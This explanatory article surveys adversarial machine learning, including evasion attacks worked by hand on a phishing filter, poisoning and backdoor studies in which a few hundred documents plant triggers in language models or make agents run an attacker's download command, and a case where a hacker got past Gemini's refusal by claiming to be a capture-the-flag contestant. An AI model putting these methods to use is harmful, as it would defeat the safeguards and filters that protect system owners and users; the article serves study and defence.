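# Adversarial machine learning, adversarial training and adversarial attack learning, and how they differ from the misuse of generative AI

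## What it means to attack a model, and why the terms are confused

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Early work dealt with spam filters. The field now also covers the vision systems of self-driving cars, chatbots, and programs that act on a user's behalf. Several related ideas share its vocabulary. Adversarial training is a defence in which developers train a model on attacks against it so that it learns to respond correctly. Adversarial attack learning has no settled meaning, but here it means training a system to produce attacks. The misuse of generative AI, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write phishing emails, may involve no attack on a model.

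Writers on security apply the word "adversarial" to all of these, and the confusion can lead a company to rely on the wrong defense. Training an image classifier to resist doctored pictures and closing the fraudster's account address separate problems, so a company that faces both needs both defenses.

### Models, training and safeguards

A model is a function that turns an input into an output, and numbers called parameters determine how it does so. In a very simple spam filter, the parameters are weights, one for each word. The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and sends the email to the spam folder if the total is above 1. Suppose "prize" weighs 2, "free" weighs 1 and "meeting" weighs −1.5. An email containing "free" and "prize" scores 3, so it goes to the spam folder. A large neural network has billions of parameters and combines them in many layers, but they serve the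 same purpose.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. During training, the developer collects emails that people have marked as spam or as honest mail, and scores the filter's answers with a loss function, whose value is high when the filter is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is right. The gradient of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient again and repeats. If θ stands for the parameters, x for an email, y for its correct label, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round of training is

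$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

After training comes deployment, when the owner puts the model to work on new inputs that nobody has labelled.

The loss depends on the email as well as the weights, so while the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of emails, an attacker can leave the weights fixed and change an email to raise it. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the standard attacks on image classifiers in these terms, as gradient descent in reverse. A spammer can attack the toy filter without calculus by adding the word "meeting" twice, which lowers the score from 3 to 0 and gets the email into the inbox. The altered email is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model err. The filter added up its weights correctly,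 and the weights may have been a fair summary of the training emails, so there is no bug for a programmer to fix.

The spam filter is a predictive model, which assigns a label or a number to its input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats predictive systems separately from generative ones, which produce new content such as text or images. A language model is a generative model that continues a text prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole document. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it take a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. An attacker who fools an agent can make it delete a file or send a payment, whereas the immediate result of fooling a chatbot is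 a bad answer.

A spam filter does one job, so its owner has little reason to restrict what people ask of it. But a language model that can find the weak points in a program can find them for the program's owner or for a thief. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical restrictions on a model's outputs or use. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls the constraints on outputs and behaviour "guardrails". Vassilev and colleagues observe that getting past these protections has become a new goal for attackers in its own right.

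### Threat models

Whether a model is secure depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A threat model is a statement of these three things, and claims about attacks or defences mean little without one.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals starting from the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely service, for instance through inputs that take unusual amounts of computing time. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model itself. For generative systems they add misuse enablement, which means circumventing the owner's technical restrictions on use. Attackers also differ in the kind of error they want. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, but a saboteur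 may want harmless activity to be flagged as malicious. Pauling and colleagues point out that a stream of false alarms can degrade an intrusion detector or cause it to wipe important data.

An attacker's capability depends on which parts of the system they can access or change. Someone who can alter only the inputs of a deployed model is limited to evasion, as the spammer was with the word "meeting". Someone who can insert or change training data can poison the model, so that it learns the wrong thing. Zax's explainer for IBM, *What is adversarial machine learning?*, gives the example of Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that kept learning after its release. Trolls on Twitter flooded it with offensive material until it posted hateful content itself. Other attackers control the model's parameters, the source code of the training program, or documents that a language model consults while it works.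 Many have only query access, which means they can send inputs and read the answers. Control over training data can also be partial. A spammer can send emails that end up in a filter's training set, but the recipients decide which of them to mark as spam. Vassilev and colleagues list this lack of control over labels as a separate condition on poisoning attacks.

Attackers' knowledge of a system ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and can compute gradients directly. In the toy filter, this attacker can read the weight of "meeting" and work out that two copies are enough. A black-box attacker knows little beyond the model's answers and has to send many versions of the email to see which get through. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the target's answers, use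 full knowledge of the surrogate to make adversarial examples for it, and then try them on the target. Grey-box attackers fall in between; for example, they may know the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it, according to Vassilev and colleagues, to test a system against the worst case, including an attacker who knows which defences are in place.

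Popular accounts of white-box attacks confuse the attacker's knowledge of a model with the ability to change it, or with the kind of model under attack. TechTarget's *What is adversarial machine learning?* describes a white-box attack as one in which the attacker gains access to the model's inner workings and changes them to produce faulty outputs, but most white-box attacks only require reading the parameters. Zax classifies attacks by the kind of model, and counts those on open-source models as white-box. This is partly right, because anyone can download an open model's parameters, but an insider or thief who has a copy of a closed model is also a white-box attacker.

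### Conflicting definitions

Sources disagree even about what the field's name means, so a company that does "adversarial machine learning" could be attacking models or defending them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, defines it as the study of machine-learning techniques that are effective against an opponent, which emphasizes defense. TechTarget calls it a technique for fooling a model with malicious input. Zax calls it "the art of tricking AI systems", whether the person doing so is a criminal or a well-meaning researcher. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) applies the term to the exploitation of vulnerabilities. NIST's taxonomy uses both meanings. Its main text describes a field that studies attacks and designs systems to withstand them, but its glossary entry for the term begins with the word "Attacks".

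These sources also differ on how much adversarial machine learning covers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre includes weaknesses in hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre limits the term to weaknesses specific to the architecture, training or operation of models, yet it includes attacks on model hardware as one of its seven classes. The difference probably matters little, because a careful operator has to secure the hardware either way.

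The confusion over "adversarial training" matters more, because definitions disagree about which side is doing the training. *Common Terminology in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary from the security-testing firm NetSPI, has an entry for "Adversarial Learning/Training" that covers both making models robust and "actively generating adversarial examples" to find out how vulnerable a model is. A separate entry for "Adversarial Training" covers only the defence. NetSPI acknowledges that definitions in this area "lack standardization", as its own table shows. Sources that define the term as a defence still differ on what the model learns. In Zax's definition, it learns the correct label for a doctored input, so a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign. In TechTarget's, the developer labels such inputs as threatening, so a doctored sign would raise an alarm. The two definitions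 are not interchangeable, because a car needs to recognise the stop sign in order to stop.

Usage differs most over the term "adversarial AI". In the glossary of its code, the UK government defines it as techniques that exploit vulnerabilities in the way AI systems work, and adds that it is not a distinct type of AI system. Google's threat analysts use "adversarial" for what hackers do with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which updates an earlier analysis titled "Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI", covers how state-backed groups and criminals use tools such as Google's own model, Gemini. The September edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is presented as an account of "The Evolution of Adversarial AI" and covers the same subject. In threat intelligence, an "adversary" is a hacking group, so anything the group does is adversarial. In machine learning,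 the word usually describes an input, or the opponent a model has to withstand. Each usage makes sense in its own field, but TechTarget uses both. Its news story *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* follows Google, while its definition page follows the machine-learning researchers.

The UK code requires developers who adopt it to build AI systems that withstand "adversarial AI attacks". Under the code's glossary, this means resisting malicious inputs and similar manipulation. A reader who had learned the phrase from Google's reports would think it meant resisting hackers who use chatbots, and would buy quite different protection. Google's analysts do distinguish the two kinds of threat in substance. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group treated AI as a tool for adversaries' operations and, separately, as a target of attacks.

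"Adversarial attack learning" is not an established term. The glossaries from NIST, NetSPI and the UK government have no entry for it. The phrase can be read in three ways, each with some support in how people write.

- **Learning to attack.** Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, set out the problem of learning enough about a classifier to construct attacks on it. The nearest entry in NetSPI's table is "Offensive Machine Learning", the use of machine learning to develop attacks on machine-learning systems.
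- **Learning from attacks.** Here the learner is the model under attack, and the phrase is another name for adversarial training.
- **Attacks on learning.** Pauling and colleagues write of "adversarial learning attacks" and mean evasion, poisoning, model stealing and the extraction of information about training data. That is the subject matter of adversarial machine learning as a whole.

From here on, "adversarial attack learning" means training a system to produce attacks on a model, since the phrase's other two meanings already have good names. This is somewhat narrower than Lowd and Meek's problem, in which the attacker may learn about a single classifier and need no trained attack system afterwards. Zax mentions a closer case, in which researchers built a bot that worked out over many trials how to camouflage malware. It got past 20 malware detectors 98% of the time.

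### Four questions for sorting a case

Since the labels are unreliable, it is safer to ask about the facts of a case. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Who acts, and against whose interest?
2. What does the actor change: an input, the training data, the actor's own system, the defended model's parameters, or nothing?
3. Does success depend on making the model depart from what its owner intended?
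4. Who suffers the harm?

The table applies them to six cases. Zax describes the stop sign, the malware bot and Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that a model trained on them learns wrong labels. The last two rows come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2025 report.

| Case | Who acts, against whom | What changes | Must the model depart from its owner's intention? | Who suffers |
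|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers make a car's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit | A saboteur, against the car's maker and users | An input | Yes | People on the road |
| Nightshade | Artists, against firms that train on their work without consent | The training data | Yes | The firm and its customers |
| A bot learns to camouflage malware | An attacker, against makers and users of malware detectors | The attacker's own system, and through it the inputs | Yes | Owners of infected computers |
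| Adversarial training | A developer, against future attackers | The defended model's parameters | No | Nobody directly |
| Malware asks a language model for commands that collect documents | A Russian state-backed group, against targets in Ukraine | Nothing | No | Owners of the documents |
| A hacker poses as a contestant to get help from Gemini | A China-linked group, against the owner of a compromised system | An input | Yes | Owners of the system |

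Asking who is attacking whom distinguishes a criminal from a tester, even when both use the same technique. The university researchers who first put stickers on stop signs did what a saboteur would do, but they aimed to expose the weakness. In red teaming, the attackers have the owner's consent. But knowing who is attacking whom does not settle who is in the right. Nightshade is a poisoning attack by any technical definition, yet many people would side with the artists who use it.

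The question about the owner's intention should be read narrowly, as whether the model responded to an input in the way its owner built it to respond. Providers generally forbid crime in their terms of use, so if "intended" covered everything an owner hopes customers will do, every misuse would be a departure and the question would not distinguish one case from another. In the malware case, the program asked an open language model, Qwen2.5-Coder, for one-line Windows commands to gather system information and copy office documents into a folder. A system administrator could ask for the same commands, and a coding model is built to supply them. Gemini, by contrast, first declined to give a detailed answer when the hacker asked it to find vulnerabilities in a compromised system. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a security competition in which contestants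 break into practice systems, and Gemini gave useful help. Even this case is less clear-cut than it looks in the table because, as Google Threat Intelligence Group notes, the same prompts from a real contestant would have been harmless. The false part of the input was the hacker's identity, which the model had no obvious way to check.

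## Adversarial machine learning: the study of attacks on models

Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning as the study of attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". Under this definition, an incident belongs to the field if somebody deliberately caused it by exploiting what the model learned from data or how it learned.

An adversarial attack must be deliberate, so accidents don't count. Snow on a stop sign can cause the same misreading as an attacker's stickers, but nobody chose where the snow fell. This difference matters for testing as well as for blame, because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. A vision system that copes with thousands of randomly dirty signs may still fail on one with a few well-placed stickers.

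Ordinary break-ins do not count as adversarial machine learning because they do not exploit a statistical weakness. If a thief guesses an administrator's password and copies a model's parameters from the server, machine learning plays no part in the theft, and the thief could have stolen payroll records the same way.

Vassilev and colleagues apply this part of the definition loosely. Their taxonomy includes work in which researchers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of hardware, and attacks that tamper with the random number generator in a training program. These methods draw more on electrical engineering and software sabotage than on statistics, and they seem to be included because their target is a model. The definition therefore fits the central cases well, but is less suited to attacks that reach the model through its hardware or code.

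For predictive models, the main classes of attack are as follows.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Control of inputs, or query access | Wrong outputs on chosen inputs |
| Energy-latency attack | Deployment | Query access | Slow or costly service for everyone |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | A model too inaccurate to use |
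| Targeted poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Wrong outputs on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, and usually deployment | Control of some training data, and usually of inputs | Chosen behaviour whenever a trigger appears |
| Model poisoning | Training | Control of parameters or of updates to them | Any of the effects of poisoned data |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Query access | Knowledge of whether a record was in the training data |
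| Model extraction | Deployment | Query access | The model's parameters, or a working copy |

Generative models are open to poisoning and privacy attacks too, and also to attacks through prompts, such as jailbreaks.

### From spam filters to gradients

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but the field's first practical problem was spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters, and Lowd and Meek did the same at about that time. Poisoning followed in 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Two years later Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter.

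In 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and the other by Biggio, independently found that they could compute adversarial examples by gradient optimisation. A linear filter has one weight per feature, so an attacker who can read the weights knows what to change. A deep network has no such list of weights, but the gradient of its output with respect to the input provides one that holds near any particular input, which made the same kind of attack possible on far more complicated models. Szegedy and colleagues used the method on image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". The literature has since grown enormously, and Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

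### Evasion as an optimisation problem

An attacker who wants a model to err on an input x first has to decide how far x may change. Let δ be the list of changes to the features of x, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss function from training. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

ε limits the size of the change δ, and p determines how to measure that size. With the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single feature, so every pixel of a picture may change slightly. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ0 norm counts how many features change, regardless of how much, which suits a sticker that covers a small patch of a sign.

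The problem has several versions. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising it for the correct one. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that would produce a chosen label. Biggio and colleagues, whose 2013 paper is also online as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), pushed the classifier's score as far towards "legitimate" as they could, so that it would misclassify the input with high confidence.

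For a deep network there is no formula for the best δ. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss near x with a straight-line approximation:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\approx L(\theta, x, y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

If no feature may change by more than ε, the product on the right is largest when every feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. The adversarial example is therefore

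$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This takes one gradient computation, so it is fast, but the approximation gets worse as the input moves away from x. A step of size ε can overshoot a narrow region where the model errs. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\big)\Big)$$

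The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the input to the nearest point within the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping, so if a pixel began at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, any value above 0.53 becomes 0.53.

Physical attacks are harder because a sticker has to work from many angles and distances and in different light. Attackers can simulate a range of viewing conditions and raise the average loss over them, a technique called expectation over transformation. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for someone else.

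### A phishing filter, worked by hand

Consider a filter that scores each message on four features, all on a scale from 0 to 1: the share of links to unfamiliar domains, the message's resemblance to the recipient's earlier mail, the density of urgent words, and the share of routine business text. It flags the message as phishing when w·x + b is above 0, where

$$w=(2,\,-1,\,1.5,\,-0.5),\qquad b=-1$$

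A phishing message has the features x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Its score is

$$2(0.6)-1(0.2)+1.5(0.4)-0.5(0.4)-1=0.4$$

so the filter flags it. The gradient of a linear score is the list of weights w, as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* notes, and it is the same for every message. The fast gradient sign method therefore involves no approximation here. The attacker moves each feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which means fewer unfamiliar links and urgent words, closer resemblance to old mail and more routine text. The new features are (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5), and the score becomes

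$$2(0.5)-1(0.3)+1.5(0.3)-0.5(0.5)-1=-0.1$$

The message passes. Each feature lowered the score by 0.1 times the absolute value of its weight. The absolute weights add up to 5, so the score fell by 0.5. A budget of 0.08 would have been just enough, since it would have lowered the score by 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, to exactly 0, and the filter flags only scores above 0.

However, an attacker edits messages and cannot set feature values directly. If the attacker needs to keep the link to the fake login page, the first feature has to stay at 0.6. The other absolute weights add up to 3, so the attacker needs a budget of 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Vassilev and colleagues describe such constraints as a general problem in security applications. Two research groups that worked on network traffic, malicious domains and phishing found that methods designed for images produced changes that were impossible in real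 traffic or web pages. An altered program still has to run, whereas almost any change to a pixel leaves a valid picture.

Evasion gets easier when the attacker can change many features. Suppose a linear model has n features whose weights all have size m. Moving every feature by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. If each feature instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by only about εm√n. The attack therefore shifts the score about √n times as much as random noise does. That factor is 2 for four features and about 388 for a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high, which has 150,528 numbers. This is why a classifier can look stable under random noise and still fail under an attack too faint for a person to notice.

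The argument holds even when the weights are small. If each weight is 1/√n, where n is the number of features, random noise has about the same effect on a large model as on a small one, but the attacker still shifts the score by ε√n.

Deep networks are not linear, and it is an open question how much of their weakness this argument explains. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, list it alongside other proposals, including the shape of the boundary between classes and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Another proposal is that models rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. If so, some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, and a model that ignored those patterns would lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

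### Evasion without the parameters

An attacker who cannot read the weights of the phishing filter can still estimate them if the filter returns its score. Raising the first feature from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the score from 0.40 to 0.42, so the weight is 2. Four such tests, plus one query for the starting score, reveal the whole gradient. Black-box attacks on neural networks use the same idea, but testing each of 150,528 numbers separately would take too many queries. These attacks instead estimate the gradient with fewer queries or search for a successful input without using a gradient. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

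The Boundary Attack is designed for systems that return only a final decision, and it works by following the boundary between the two classes. Applied to the phishing filter, it would start from a message that passes and change it in small random steps towards the phishing message the attacker wants to send, rejecting any step that triggers a flag. The result is a message close to that phishing message that the filter still lets through.

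With a surrogate model, an attacker can avoid most or all queries to the target. This works because models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries, so an input that crosses the surrogate's boundary may also cross the target's. Demontis and colleagues found that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. In one demonstration, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the real system.

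### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker intervenes while the model is still learning. Attackers who control some of the training data can state their aim as an optimisation problem with a second problem inside it:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L\big(\theta^*,\,D_{\text{test}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta,\,D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_p)$$

Here D_p is the poisoned data, and θ* denotes the parameters learned from the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker wants those parameters to perform badly on the test data. This problem is much harder to solve than evasion because, in principle, each candidate D_p requires retraining the model.

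Simple poisoning attacks often don't use the optimisation. Nelson and colleagues wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts sending legitimate messages to the spam folder. In the toy spam filter, the weight of "meeting" would rise from −1.5 towards a positive number. The attackers did not need to tamper with labels, because recipients correctly marked these messages as spam.

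The owner of a filter ruined in this way will probably notice the drop in accuracy, but a backdoor is harder to find. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch on a picture or an odd phrase in a text, to some training examples and pairs it with the behaviour they want. The model learns to link the two because they always appear together in the poisoned examples. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the method on image classifiers in 2017 with an attack called BadNets.

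Large training sets seemed to give large language models some protection against poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

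The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing chat model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

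An attacker who can publish 250 web pages therefore does not need to publish more when the developer collects more data. But producing gibberish is a modest goal. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened another backdoor in the study, which switched the model's language from English to German. The study did not establish whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant or an agent.

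Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found one that did. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to train them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

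The most effective poison Hu and colleagues used was a set of changelogs, forum answers and similar documents that stated, as if it were routine, that a certain situation called for the command, rather than conversations in which an agent ran it. The best trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on that company's computers. An attacker using such a trigger need not plant anything after training, because the victim's own files supply it. This contradicts the 2025 claim by Vassilev and colleagues that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data.

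The largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. This is a generous measure of success, since an agent that ran the command on 8% of attempts at every prompt would score about 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that it is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. When the trigger was a string of rare characters planted in the agent's reading material, the largest model scored only 10.5%.

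For their main result, Hu and colleagues also poisoned 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But they still saw some successes when only 0.0005% of the tokens, or 500,000, were poisoned. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

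Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, but poison that works without a trigger may behave differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack in which posts in public online discussions favour one entity over another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the share of answers in which a 65-million-parameter model preferred the favoured entity rose by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the rise was 7.4 points, or about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. A possible reason for the contrast is that instruction tuning trains a model extensively on ordinary questions but never on the trigger.

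Halder and colleagues studied a cruder kind of damage, the loss of quality on clean text as the poison rate r grows. They found that it roughly follows a power law, C·r^a. In their training runs a was not a whole number, although the obvious prediction is 2. A little poison shifts the parameters in proportion to r, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, a small shift should do damage in proportion to its square. They show mathematically that a smooth model of training cannot easily produce non-integer exponents, and they build a different model that can, in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. In some versions of that model a is as low as ½, so cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage only tenfold, compared with ten-thousandfold if a were 2.

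Poisoning a training set can be cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, would cost about $60. Such collections are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who takes over an address can change what later users download from it. The survey also describes an attack that plants five documents for a system to retrieve when answering a particular question, which succeeds more than 90% of the time. This attack changes the model's input but not its parameters, so it is closer to indirect prompt injection than to poisoning in the sense used here.

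Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory, mainly to systems that keep learning from new data. Besides the attack on the chatbot Tay, Vassilev and colleagues report that spammers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's filter. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that shares information about malware, which caused the service to misclassify that family.

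Some attackers poison a model's parameters directly instead of its training data. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server, which averages them. If there are 100 devices, a malicious one can multiply its update by 100 so that it has its full effect after averaging. Servers can discard updates that look unusual, but attackers can design theirs to look normal.

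Defences against backdoors generally look for poisoned data before training or for signs of a trigger afterwards. Many of the methods that reconstruct triggers assume a fixed pattern, such as the same patch in the same corner of every picture. That assumption fails for the backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which used file paths as triggers and worked on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

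### Membership inference and model extraction

Privacy attacks extract information from a model without changing it. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease, finding a person's record among them can reveal that person's diagnosis.

The basic method uses a model's tendency to fit its training examples better than new ones, since training lowers the loss on those examples. Yeom and colleagues proposed comparing the loss on a record with the average training loss. If the average is 0.20 and the record's loss is 0.05, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set. But an easy record may have a low loss even if it wasn't in the training set. Shokri and colleagues therefore trained many "shadow" models on their own data, so that they knew which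 records each model had been trained on, and used these models to train a classifier to distinguish training records from others.

The second approach can require thousands of models, yet Vassilev and colleagues report that the two do about equally well when false positives have to be rare. That test matters because an attack that is slightly better than chance on everyone is useless to a blackmailer, who would prefer to be nearly certain about a few people. Carlini and colleagues later found a compromise called LiRA, which trains fewer shadow models and estimates how confident a model usually is about a given record when it was trained on that record and when it was not.

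Related attacks reconstruct training records or infer facts about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of people in it with a sensitive characteristic.

The best-known protection for individual records is differential privacy. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

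The ε here is a privacy budget, unrelated to the budget for evasion. If it is 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, so nobody can learn much about whether that person is in the data. This limits membership inference by definition. But a small ε reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of about 330 million under the formula above. The theoretical guarantee is then almost meaningless, but the protection in practice may be much better, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing it with real attacks.

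Differential privacy offers no guarantee against model extraction, in which an attacker recovers a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. If the phishing filter returns scores, an attacker can recover its parameters with five queries. An input of all zeros gives the score −1, which is b. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, so the first weight is 2, and three more queries of this kind give the other weights. If the filter returns only verdicts, the attacker cannot find the exact numbers, because doubling w and b doubles every score without changing any verdict. For practical purposes, however, a filter with the doubled numbers is a perfect copy.

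Tramèr and colleagues were the first to steal models from commercial services, including logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues later showed that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even producing a functionally equivalent copy can be computationally intractable. These results concern the general case and do not protect simple models like the phishing filter. An attacker also doesn't always need an exact copy, since an approximate one can serve as a surrogate for evasion attacks. There is dispute over whether training a language model on a rival's answers, called distillation, also counts as extraction.

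### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use mathematical evasion methods. They found no such case in a public database of AI incidents. They then obtained data from a security company whose commercial detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages by their appearance. Human analysts examine the pages that the detector cannot classify confidently.

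Vassilev and colleagues report that the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples, though Apruzzese and colleagues give 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 in their own slides. The attackers had made the 100 pages with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and showed no sign of having used optimisation.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the full count of tactics. The most common tactic, changing the style of the company's name, appeared on 25 pages. Blurry logos appeared on 23, cropping on 20 and masking on only 3. The counts for all tactics add up to 147, so some pages combined several. These tactics require no knowledge of the model. A phisher who suspects the detector looks for a bank's logo can blur it and see whether victims still arrive.

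The evidence does not fully support the study's title. Two researchers inferred the tactics from the pages and could not ask the phishers what they had done. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients but that "we cannot prove it (yet)". The study could also have missed the most sophisticated attackers, because its sample consists of pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attack like that of Biggio and colleagues tries to make the detector confident that a malicious page is legitimate, and a page that succeeded would not have gone to the analysts.

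There are still good reasons to think such attackers are uncommon. Simple tricks work and take less effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, but a criminal may care more about finishing early.

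Attackers can also learn less from real systems than from laboratory models. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which do not use machine learning, and the outer ones can block an account that sends many test messages. The detector does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message caused the response, or that a model was involved.

A phisher also has to fool the person reading the page. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people and found that phishing pages missed by the commercial detector were easier to recognise as phishing than ordinary phishing pages. Blurring a logo can therefore get a page past the detector but deceive fewer people. Of four alterations the researchers made themselves, only added typos were clearly more noticeable. The other three deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages.

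Other evidence points to simple methods. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, studied 386 real phishing emails and found that attackers combine known ways of disguising a message, such as putting the text in an image. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks or pictures of other people. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man later used wigs to get past its face recognition as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

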